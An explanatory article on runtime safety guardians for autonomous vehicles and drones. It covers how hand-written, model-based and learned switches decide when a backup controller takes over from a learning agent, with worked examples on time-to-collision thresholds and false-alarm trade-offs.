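# Rule-based and learned switches for deciding when a safety guardian takes control of an autonomous agent

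## Agents, guardians and the switch between them

A safety guardian is control software that monitors an autonomous system, called the agent, and takes over when the agent is heading for harm. The agent may be a driving program that is still learning in a simulator, or the autopilot of a small drone. The guardian has two parts: a backup policy, which controls the vehicle after a takeover, and a switch, which determines at each moment whether the agent or the backup policy is in control. Some engineers write the switch by hand, for example as a minimum distance to the next vehicle. Others calculate it from a model of how the vehicle moves, or fit it to data. The switch has to act early enough to prevent accidents, but not so early that it stops the agent from doing its job.

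Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare the arrangement to a driving lesson. The student drives, and the instructor takes the wheel when an accident looks likely. The student is the agent, the instructor's driving is the backup policy, and the instructor's judgement of when to take the wheel is the switch. An intervention is any stretch of road on which the instructor drives.

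A backup policy that can also do the task well, as a driving instructor can, is called an expert. Many backup policies are not experts. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) guard a simulated six-rotor drone with a backup policy that cuts the rotors and opens a parachute, which brings the drone down gently but never gets it to its destination. A driving instructor both decides when to take over and does the driving, but in software the switch and the backup policy are separate parts that can fail separately. Even an excellent backup policy is useless if the switch gives it control too late to prevent a crash.

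### States, actions, rewards and costs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the driver does at one step, such as setting the steering, accelerator and brake. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each state, usually expressed as probabilities over the possible actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a single drive.

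A reward is a number the agent receives after each step for progress on its task. In MetaDrive, the driving simulator that Peng and colleagues used, the reward grows with movement toward the destination, and the agent gets another 20 points for arriving. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so it measures how well the agent did the task. The cost counts safety violations. In MetaDrive, each collision with a vehicle or obstacle adds 1 to the cost.

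Return and cost need separate columns because a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a grid world with lava tiles in which an agent without a guardian settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

Most learning methods give less weight to rewards that are further in the future. They multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the 20 points for arriving are worth about 7.3 points to a driver 100 steps from the destination.

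A value function estimates future return. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from following that policy from state s onward. A value function that uses costs instead of rewards predicts future harm.

### The switch as a function

The switch is a function T(s, a) of the state and of the action the agent proposes. It returns 0 when the agent may act and 1 when the backup policy acts instead. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the student chooses action a in state s, and ρ(a | s) the same for the instructor. The car then follows neither policy. It follows a mixed policy μ:

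μ(a | s) = (1 − T(s, a)) · π(a | s) + F(s) · ρ(a | s)

F(s) is the probability that the student proposes an action the switch rejects, which is the sum of T(s, a′) · π(a′ | s) over all actions a′. Peng and colleagues derive this formula for their switch, which rejects actions an expert would be unlikely to take.

Suppose that before a bend the student brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and that the switch gives the instructor control whenever the student chooses to accelerate. The instructor then brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1. Overall, the car brakes with probability 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69, coasts with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31, and never accelerates.

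Some switches look only at the state. F(s) then equals T(s), and the formula reduces to the one that Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use for guarded learning in general:

μ(a | s) = (1 − T(s)) · π(a | s) + T(s) · ρ(a | s)

An instructor of this sort takes the wheel at a dangerous bend even if the student was about to brake.

### Origin in the Simplex architecture

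The design was proposed for industrial control software before it was used with learning agents. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars. They proposed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers replace control software while the plant runs and keeps a trusted safety controller in reserve in case the new software malfunctions. They demonstrated it by balancing an inverted pendulum and inviting the audience to put bugs into its controller.

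*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process. In 2001 Lui Sha turned it into the general principle that a simple controller engineers can verify guards a complex one they cannot. Foo's slides on Sha's paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

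The new software is now often a neural network. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and guard it on a pendulum and a small rover. The backup still need not match the agent's abilities, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex.

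Simplex also supplied the idea of a recoverable set, the states from which the backup policy can keep the system safe from then on. The switch has to act before the system leaves this set, which is usually well before anything has gone wrong. Foo gives the example of a car that starts braking just before it hits a wall, too late to prevent the collision. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply this idea to a rover whose backup policy only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. By the same formula, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, so if a wall is 24 metres ahead, the car has already left the recoverable set.

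Engineers can rarely compute the set exactly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that overestimating it is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the switch fire early and reduces performance.

### Guardians in training and in deployment

Some guardians protect an agent only while it is learning, as a driving instructor protects a student. Others stay in place permanently, such as the parachute system of Lazarus and colleagues, which flies on every mission because its purpose is to make an unverified autopilot acceptable in use.

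Guardians used in training and guardians used in deployment need different measurements. Peng and colleagues train their agent under a guardian, then test it without one on 50 unseen road scenes. Collisions in that test show how well the agent learned to drive, but they are only indirect evidence of how well the switch protected anyone. Collisions during training show that more directly. With a deployment guardian, the agent and guardian are tested together, so a good safety result may be due entirely to the guardian.

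Agents trained under a guardian can perform much worse without it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task, some under a guardian and some without, and tested each agent with the guardian on and off. In one set-up for two-dimensional docking, agents trained under a guardian succeeded in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off, because they had come to depend on it. The same training created no dependence on the pendulum. In docking, dependence varied with the random seed, so some agents became dependent while others with identical settings did not.

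Penalising agents for each intervention made them less likely to depend on the guardian, but did not rule it out. In three-dimensional docking, penalised agents did about as well alone (92%) as with the guardian (89%), but in two dimensions they dropped from 73% with the guardian to 46% alone. Across all the experiments, the agents that most consistently did well alone had trained without a guardian and with a penalty for each actual violation. This is a serious argument against using a guardian during training in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but a weaker one when training a real car.

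Part of the explanation is that a student with an instructor sees different situations from a student alone. The instructor steers away from the ditch, so the student never practises getting out of one. Xue and colleagues proved an upper limit on this difference. The limit shrinks as interventions become rarer or as the student and instructor agree more.

Formal guarantees do not carry over to deployment without the safety mechanism either. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, note that a safety mechanism in the training loop guarantees only the actions that have passed through it, so it must stay on in deployment for the guarantee to hold. Their method trains a racing controller to drive without one. It cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, but it does not guarantee safety.

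The same guardian can shape a policy during training and then maintain a minimum level of safety in use, as in *Learning When to Act* (2026). *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same safety filter in both stages. A filter is similar to a switch, but it replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, and the robot learns tactics that avoid needless corrections. A policy's dependence on its guardian does little harm in these systems as long as nobody removes the guardian.

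### One-way and two-way switches

A parachute cannot be repacked during a flight, so once the drone's switch returns 1, it keeps returning 1 until the episode ends. Lazarus and colleagues call this a one-way switch. Phan and colleagues write that traditional Simplex also worked this way, with the backup controller staying in charge permanently after a takeover.

A driving instructor who takes the wheel must later give it back, which needs a second condition for returning control. Reversing the takeover condition works badly. If the instructor takes over at one metre from the road edge and lets go at 1.01 metres, the wheel may change hands several times a second. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

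Phan and colleagues therefore require more than the absence of danger before the guardian returns control. In one version, the guardian simulates the agent's driving some steps ahead and returns control only if no new takeover would follow. In a simpler version, it waits until the system is a set distance inside the takeover boundary. In both versions, the switch's decision depends on whether the agent or the guardian is currently driving, so the state s includes this information. While the backup policy drives, their system also retrains the agent on what it would have done, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

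The consequences of a mistaken takeover depend on the guardian. A driving instructor who grabs the wheel unnecessarily interrupts the student's practice for a few seconds, while a parachute deployed unnecessarily ends the mission.

### Four outcomes and the operating curve

A guardian can make two kinds of error in an episode. In a missed danger, it intervenes too late or not at all when an intervention was needed. In a false alarm, it intervenes when no harm would have occurred otherwise.

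Most switches compute some measure of danger and act when it passes a threshold. For example, an instructor might rate the danger from 0 to 1 during 1,000 drives, 100 of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened. All figures in the table are invented, and every needed intervention is assumed to succeed.

| Takeover threshold | Needed and made | Missed danger | False alarm | Not needed, not made | Drives with an intervention | Drives without a crash |
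|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 (late) | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.5 (middle) | 85 | 15 | 90 | 810 | 17.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 (early) | 97 | 3 | 360 | 540 | 45.7% | 99.7% |

Lowering the threshold prevents more crashes but causes more false alarms, and the number of extra false alarms per prevented crash rises as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 prevents 25 crashes and adds 72 false alarms, or about three per crash. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents 12 more crashes and adds 270 false alarms, or more than 22 per crash. Of these three settings, 0.2 is best only if a crash is at least 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely the case with a human instructor, but it may not be for a parachute over an empty field.

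Lazarus and colleagues plot such results as a System Operating Characteristic curve. The horizontal axis shows the probability that the guardian intervenes, the vertical axis shows the probability that the system stays safe, and each threshold is one point on the curve. Good switches lie toward the upper left. In the invented example, a perfect switch would intervene in 10% of drives and prevent every crash.

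The curve helps avoid a common error in comparing switches, which is to mistake more frequent intervention for better recognition of danger. Suppose a rival switch keeps 99.0% of drives free of crashes and intervenes in 30% of them, while the middle setting in the table keeps 98.5% free of crashes. An instructor could match the rival on both counts by using the early threshold on a random 44% of drives and the middle threshold on the rest, so the rival is only more cautious than the middle setting. A claim that one switch recognises danger better than another needs a comparison at equal rates of intervention, or along the whole curve.

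The four outcomes in the table are hard to count because once the guardian takes control, nobody can see what the agent would have done. In a simulator, researchers can find out by rerunning the same episode with the guardian off. Lazarus and colleagues tested every policy in the same random winds, including the autopilot with no guardian, which left its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. An episode on a real road can't be rerun, so people have to judge whether a given takeover was a false alarm.

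## Distance and time thresholds, and the dangers they miss

The simplest switch compares one measurement with one fixed number. A parking sensor works this way when it beeps because the bumper has come within half a metre of a wall. A guardian with a distance rule takes control instead of beeping. If d is the gap to the vehicle ahead and d_min is the smallest gap the engineer allows, the switch is

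T(s) = 1 if d < d_min, otherwise 0

A road-edge rule has the same form but uses the distance to the edge of the road instead of the gap. Both rules depend only on the state, not on the action the agent proposes.

### Braking for a stationary car

Suppose the minimum gap is 10 metres and the backup policy brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) comes up behind a stationary car. By the stopping formula v²/(2a), it needs 25²/12, or about 52 metres, to stop. The rule fires at 10 metres, about 42 metres too late. Braking over that distance lowers the speed only to √(25² − 2 × 6 × 10), or about 22 metres per second, by the time the car hits the stationary one.

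In a traffic jam, at 2 metres per second, the car can stop in 33 centimetres, but the same rule still triggers at 10 metres. Cars in a jam are seldom that far apart, so the backup policy would be in control almost all the time. Raising the minimum to 52 metres would prevent the crash on the fast road but make the car useless in town.

A time-to-collision rule takes speed into account. If Δv is the closing speed, meaning how much faster the car behind is moving, then

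TTC = d / Δv if Δv > 0, otherwise infinite

The switch returns 1 when the time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. The stopping formula gives the smallest threshold that lets the agent stop before hitting a stationary car. Braking takes Δv²/(2a) metres, which the agent would cover at its original speed in Δv/(2a) seconds. This minimum is 0.17 seconds at 2 metres per second, 0.8 seconds at 10 and 2.1 seconds at 25.

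| Speed toward a stationary car | Distance needed to stop | 10 m rule fires at | 1.5 s rule fires at | 3 s rule fires at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.3 m | 10 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 10 m | 15 m | 30 m |
| 25 m/s | 52.1 m | 10 m (hits at 22 m/s) | 37.5 m (hits at 13 m/s) | 75 m |

The time rules adapt to the car's speed much better than the distance rule does, but imperfectly. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, while the distance at which a time rule triggers grows only in proportion to speed. A time threshold long enough for the motorway is therefore longer than necessary on slower roads.

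### Following too closely

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 10 metres behind another car at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so time-to-collision is infinite and the rule does not trigger.

Then the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After t seconds the gap is 10 − 3t² metres and the closing speed is 6t metres per second. After 0.86 seconds, time-to-collision has dropped to 1.5 seconds, the gap is 7.8 metres and the closing speed is 5.2 metres per second. The guardian now brakes as hard as the leader, so the closing speed stays the same and the cars collide 1.5 seconds later at 5.2 metres per second. A 3-second threshold only reduces the impact speed to 3.1 metres per second. Preventing the collision requires a threshold of about 4 seconds, even with brakes that respond instantly.

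The 10-metre distance rule does better here because it triggers as soon as the gap begins to shrink. But the gap was already too short before the leader braked. A rule can detect that only if it accounts for what the leader could do next, as the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does.

### The road edge

Distance to the road edge has the same weakness. Suppose a guardian takes control when a car is less than 1 metre from the edge, and two cars are each travelling at 25 metres per second. The first is half a metre from the edge of a straight road and parallel to it. The guardian takes control, although the car would never reach the edge on its present course. The second is 2 metres from the edge and pointing 10 degrees toward it. It moves sideways at 25 × sin 10°, or 4.3 metres per second, and will leave the road in 0.46 seconds, but the guardian does not take control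 because the car is still more than 1 metre from the edge.

The backup policy could still save this car by steering at once. With a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car follows an arc with a radius of 104 metres and needs 104 × (1 − cos 10°), or 1.6 metres, of width to straighten out. It has 2 metres now but will have only 1 metre when the rule fires, so it will go off the road even though the guardian has taken control.

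An engineer can replace the distance with a time to the edge, e / (v · sin θ), where e is the distance to the edge, v is the speed and θ is the angle toward the edge. This handles both cars correctly, but only while the road stays straight. The first car is driving parallel to the edge, so its time to the edge is infinite until the road bends. If the road then curves across its path with a radius of 200 metres and the car keeps going straight, it crosses the remaining half metre to the edge in 0.57 seconds.

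### Disagreement over the threshold

Traffic researchers use time-to-collision as a surrogate safety measure, a substitute for crash counts, because crashes are too rare to study directly at most sites. An encounter counts as a conflict when its time-to-collision falls below a threshold, and a junction with many conflicts counts as dangerous. Both these researchers and engineers who design switches are looking for the value at which ordinary driving becomes dangerous.

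Studies do not agree on a time-to-collision threshold. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), a study of a toll plaza at a tunnel, gives a general range of 1 to 3 seconds and uses 3 seconds for slight conflicts and 1.5 for severe ones. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) gives a range of 1.5 to 4 seconds. In a simulated hurricane evacuation, *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses 1.5 seconds for human drivers but 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles, on the grounds that they react faster. But faster reactions do not shorten the braking distance. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, a threshold of 0.5 seconds leaves enough room to avoid a collision only at closing speeds up to 6 metres per second.

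Some of the disagreement over thresholds comes from differences in who has to respond. *Highway traffic data* (2019) cites a test-track study of 64 deliberately distracted drivers. Only a quarter of them avoided a collision when warned 2.1 seconds before impact, about 33 metres away at 55 km/h. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop from that speed, so the drivers had 0.9 seconds to react. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) report in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that people take 1 to 1.3 seconds on average to brake for an obstacle. A guardian that brakes immediately would have stopped with more than 13 metres to spare. Engineers therefore can't assume that a threshold from research on driver warnings suits a guardian.

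Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that time-to-collision values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds indicate little about the true risk of a crash, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They argue that the measure becomes reliable only close to zero. But at 25 metres per second, a guardian has to start braking for a stationary car at 2.1 seconds, well inside the unclear range. If it waits until the measure is reliable, it can no longer stop in time.

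The right threshold also depends on the place and the traffic. Jiao and colleagues note that three seconds can be dangerous between fast cars on a highway, but not between two drivers cooperating in a lane change or slowing for an urban junction. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) warns that a single threshold can overestimate or underestimate safety, because drivers accept different gaps in free-flowing and congested traffic. *Traffic flow clustering framework using drone video trajectories* (2023) used a clustering algorithm to separate conflicts from ordinary encounters on a freeway. The resulting time-to-collision threshold was higher than the usual preset value and identified more conflicts.

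*PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors intersections with laser scanners, shows what happens when a time threshold is too high. With a threshold of 2.5 seconds, the conflict rates at two intersections reached 102.7% and 113.3%, because the system counted several pairs of vehicles in the same moments instead of separate critical events. The developers chose 1.5 seconds.

Another approach is to infer the threshold from what drivers do. Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, modelled drivers at roundabouts as a mixture of a routine and a defensive style. The shift toward defensive driving was steepest at a time-to-collision of about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. When they repeated the analysis with a measure that also included acceleration and curvature, one of the thresholds was an implausible 34 seconds. Even the stable result of 0.8 to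 1.1 seconds describes when people change their behaviour, which is not necessarily when a guardian would have to take control.

### An early test with learning agents

Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, tested how the size of a danger zone affects a learning agent in six simulated tasks. In three, an agent moves around a map with traps; in one, a robot arm pushes an upright block; and in two, a robot hand turns a pen or an egg. A person defined danger separately for each task. Around each trap, the danger zone was a circle of a chosen radius. The egg broke at a force of 20 newtons, so with a margin of 1 newton, danger began at 19.

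Inside the danger zone, the guardian searched a memory for actions that had led out of danger in similar states. If the agent's proposed action was among them, the guardian allowed it. Otherwise, the guardian replaced it with the remembered action that had earned the most reward.

Hsu and colleagues found that larger danger zones led to fewer failures in most tasks. They explain that the agent may have too little time with a small zone and may learn to be too cautious with a large one. The block was an exception. They had defined its danger zone by height, and a large zone did not precisely capture when it tipped. A better threshold may not help when the measurement is a poor guide to the danger.

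Their threshold test measured failures but not rewards, so it does not show how much a larger zone reduces reward. A rival method in the same experiments, which treated every state within a set number of steps before a failure as dangerous, gives some idea. In one navigation task, it had the lowest failure rate of all the methods and also the lowest reward.

### Sideways collisions

Ordinary time-to-collision accounts only for movement along the lane. Suppose two cars drive side by side at the same speed, 1 metre apart, and one drifts toward the other at 0.5 metres per second. They will touch in 2 seconds, but neither is catching up with the other, so time-to-collision is infinite.

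A two-dimensional version calculates one time for each direction and checks whether the vehicles would really meet:

TTC_lon = lengthwise gap / lengthwise closing speed, if the vehicles overlap sideways at that time, otherwise infinite

TTC_lat = sideways gap / sideways closing speed, if the vehicles overlap lengthwise at that time, otherwise infinite

TTC_2D = the smaller of the two

In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) adapted this formula to trucks with trailers. The earlier version assumed that both vehicles point in the same direction, which fails when a tractor has begun to turn and its trailer has not. They simulated 30 collisions in which a truck cut in front of a car, half of them sideswipes. In one sideswipe, ordinary time-to-collision indicated a collision at first but stopped indicating one about 1.5 seconds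 before impact.

The new formula correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, while the earlier two-dimensional formula identified 7. The earlier formula predicted a collision every time, but often of the wrong type and at the wrong moment. At 1.38 seconds before a sideswipe, its average timing error was 32%, compared with 10% for the new formula. For rear-end collisions, the earlier formula was slightly more accurate. Since all 30 simulations ended in a collision, they provide no information about false alarms.

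Two-dimensional measures can also show when a car could avoid a collision by steering, which a braking rule does not consider. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines risk as the smallest constant acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid the collision. At 25 metres per second and 40 metres from a stationary car, braking alone would take 7.8 metres per second squared, more than the car in the earlier example can manage. Moving 2 metres sideways in the 1.6 seconds available takes only about 1.6 metres per second squared. The guardian can use this escape only if the next lane is free and its backup policy can steer.

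Some measures that suit crossing traffic, such as post-encroachment time, are useless for a switch. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it, so it can be measured only after the encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, makes this distinction and concludes that no single measure is valid in every situation. It also cites a finding that one-dimensional time-to-collision can differ from higher-dimensional versions by roughly 20%, even below 1.5 seconds.

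### Why more rules do not close the gaps

An engineer who knows about these failures can add a rule for each one, such as a minimum distance, a time-to-collision, a time to the road edge or a sideways time. The guardian takes over if any rule fires. This reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. If ten rules each fire needlessly in 2% of harmless drives, independently of one another, the guardian intervenes needlessly in about 18% of those drives.

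Adding a condition can also make a rule narrower. *Highway traffic data* cites a study in which considering drivers' intentions, for example from turn or brake signals, reduced false positives. But if the rule fires only when another car is close and signalling, the guardian misses drivers who change lanes without signalling.

Danger often depends on a combination of conditions that are harmless separately. Li and colleagues give the example of low friction, late braking and poor visibility. Simulators almost always vary such conditions independently, so the combination does not appear in tests at a realistic rate.

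Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second in rain, and its sensors detect an obstacle 80 metres ahead, the limit of their range. If the tyres grip well, the car can stop in 52 metres. On a slippery surface that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 78 metres and still stops in time. If the surface is good but the brakes respond half a second late, it needs 65 metres. If the surface is slippery and the brakes are late, it needs 91 metres and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. In clear weather, with a sensor range of 200 metres, the car would stop in time even with the slippery road and late brakes.

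No threshold on friction, delay or visibility alone separates the crash from the safe cases. A guardian could intervene whenever visibility falls below 91 metres at this speed, but then it would also intervene in every case where the car would have stopped. The engineer could instead write a rule for the exact combination, but dividing speed, heading, friction, other drivers' intentions and hidden areas into only four levels each gives 1,024 combinations to consider.

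Hidden areas are particularly difficult because the car cannot measure the gap or closing speed to, for example, a pedestrian behind a parked van until they step out. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) needs 16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the car hits them at 7 metres per second, even if the distance rule triggers braking immediately. A rule that slowed the car beside every parked van would prevent this, but it would also slow the car on most city streets.

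Combining existing measures, even with machine learning, does not fully solve the problem because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, the assumptions behind each measure still limit the combination. For example, if none of the measures includes friction, no weighting of them can detect ice.

### Measures learned from driving data

The alternative is to learn what is normal in each situation and treat large departures from it as dangerous. Jiao and colleagues trained a statistical model on lane changes that drones had filmed on German highways. Given the vehicles' speeds, sizes, directions and other details, the model estimates how the gaps between vehicles are distributed in that situation. Let F(d) be the share of such gaps that are smaller than d. The measure is then

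C = (1 − F(d))^n

C is the probability that n ordinary encounters of the same kind would all have gaps of at least d, the observed gap. The larger n is, the rarer a gap has to be before it counts as a conflict. The researchers set n to 17 and issued a warning when C exceeded 0.5, which happens when the gap is among the smallest 4% for its situation.

The result is a distance rule whose minimum changes with the context. Suppose typical gaps are 30 metres on a fast road and 4 metres in a traffic jam, and the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The warning then comes at 12.5 metres on the fast road and 1.7 metres in the jam.

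They tested the measure on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded American drivers in the early 2000s. The comparison also included the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, Δv²/(2d), which is the braking needed to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. It also included the proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by the distance the following car needs to stop.

| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes detected | Events with a false alarm |
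|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 of 66 | 17 of 66 |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash | 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Time-to-collision | 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Learned measure | n = 17 | 63 of 66 | 3 of 66 |

The learned measure detected one more near-crash than time-to-collision and raised three more false alarms, so the two performed about equally well. The test conditions favoured time-to-collision, because most of the events were rear-end conflicts, which suit the formula, and because the researchers chose its threshold using the same events on which they scored it. The evidence on false alarms is also limited, because they counted only the first 3 seconds of each event as safe driving, a little over 3 minutes in total. Still, it is impressive that a model trained on recent German lane changes worked at all on American near-crashes from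 more than 15 years earlier.

The difference was much larger when Jiao and colleagues applied both measures to 13,364 lane changes. They found 750 conflicts, of which 67 were flagged by both measures, 18 only by time-to-collision and 665 only by the learned measure. Nobody knows how many of the 665 were dangerous. Many may be sideways conflicts that time-to-collision cannot detect, but the learned measure flagged almost nine times as many conflicts overall and may just be more cautious.

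*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to larger collections of everyday driving data. Its new measure, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure, can also include road conditions. In the paper's analysis, road surface condition, the other vehicle's direction and movements over the previous second were among the strongest influences on estimated risk.

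Such a measure still assumes that unusual gaps are dangerous and common ones are safe. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, argue that neither assumption always holds. For example, on a road where most people tailgate, a 10-metre gap at 25 metres per second is normal, and a model trained there would not flag it.

Their own method learns from dangerous events as well as ordinary driving. Nobody can say exactly how risky a given moment was, but it is often clear which of two moments was riskier. A moment just before a crash or near-crash was usually riskier than an earlier one in the same event. A moment from a near-crash was riskier than one from an uneventful drive. A situation also becomes riskier if the gap shrinks and everything else stays the same. A neural network gives each moment a score R, and training adjusts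 the scores so that they fit these comparisons. The modelled probability that moment i is riskier than moment j is

P(i riskier than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))

Li and colleagues compared this score with the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure and three formulas, using 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study. Time advantage is the predicted time gap between two vehicles at the point where their paths cross. The emergency index is based on the braking needed to keep them apart. The false-alarm rates below are averages over thresholds that catch between 90% and 100% of dangerous sequences.

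| Measure | Source of the measure | Share of warnings that were correct, with at least 90% of dangers caught | Average false-alarm rate | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | Formula | 65.4% | 20% | 3.3 s |
| Time advantage | Formula | 98.1% | 16% | 2.9 s |
| Emergency index | Formula | 97.3% | 16% | 3.5 s |
| Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure | Learned from ordinary driving | 97.2% | 17% | 3.5 s |
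| Comparison-based score | Learned from dangerous and safe driving | 99.4% | 3% | 4.3 s |

When two-dimensional time-to-collision was set to detect 80% of dangers, 99.3% of its warnings were correct. Detecting 90% required a threshold so loose that a third of its warnings were false. But the other two formulas did about as well as the measure learned from ordinary driving. On this evidence, learning alone gave no advantage, and the large improvement came from training on examples of danger.

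The new score had the advantage of being trained on events from the same study, although the researchers always tested it on events they had held back. It also outperformed the older measures on crashes from a second, larger study that was not used in training. For all five measures, a much smaller percentage of warnings would be correct on a real road, because more than half of the test sequences were dangerous.

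*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) combines a physical formula with learning. A model learns how much time is safe in each context, but the middle of its estimate must stay within set bounds around the formula's result.

### The case for hand-written rules

A hand-written rule needs no record of past crashes, and such records are hard to get. The 100-Car study recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes in about 2 million miles of driving, and Jiao and colleagues could reconstruct the vehicles' movements in only 11 of the crashes and 169 of the near-crashes. An engineer building a guardian for a new kind of vehicle may have no such data, but can still measure how hard the vehicle brakes and calculate a threshold.

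Formulas are also fast to calculate. Behera and colleagues report that even their formula for a truck and trailer takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second, while a collision-avoidance system typically needs an answer at least every tenth of a second.

People can also find a rule's mistakes by reading it, without a simulator or a test drive. They can see that a 10-metre rule fails at 25 metres per second, or that time-to-collision ignores tailgating. A tester can place a car just inside and just outside the threshold and confirm that the switch behaves as intended. After an accident, an investigator can repeat the calculation from the recorded gap and speeds to establish whether the guardian should have acted. An investigator can also repeat a neural network's calculation, but the result does not explain why one situation scored higher than another.

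A simple rule may therefore be better where the range of situations is narrow. On a straight test track with one other vehicle, known tyres and a speed limit, an engineer can check the threshold against every case that matters, which is not possible in a city.

The audit has to include the sensors. Salah and colleagues warn that noise and brief losses of view can distort a safety measure enough to hide a real conflict or create a false one, and smoothing the data adds a delay. When Behera and colleagues added acceleration to their formula, they had to estimate it from changes in speed, and filtering out the noise delayed the signal by about a quarter of a second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 6 metres in that time.

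## Rules computed from a model of motion

A car's safe following distance depends on its speed, its brakes and what the car ahead does next. An engineer can use equations of motion to calculate when the guardian has to take over, instead of choosing a threshold by judgement.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematically defined driving rules. One of them gives the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane:

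d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_brake) − v_f² / (2·a_front)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The terms are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which the agent drives, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until the rear car starts to brake. For a guardian, this is the wait until its next check plus the delay in the brakes.
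- a_acc is the hardest the rear car could accelerate during the response time.
- a_brake is the braking the rear car can count on after that.
- a_front is the hardest the front car could brake.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming it accelerates the whole time. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance because the front car also keeps moving while it brakes.

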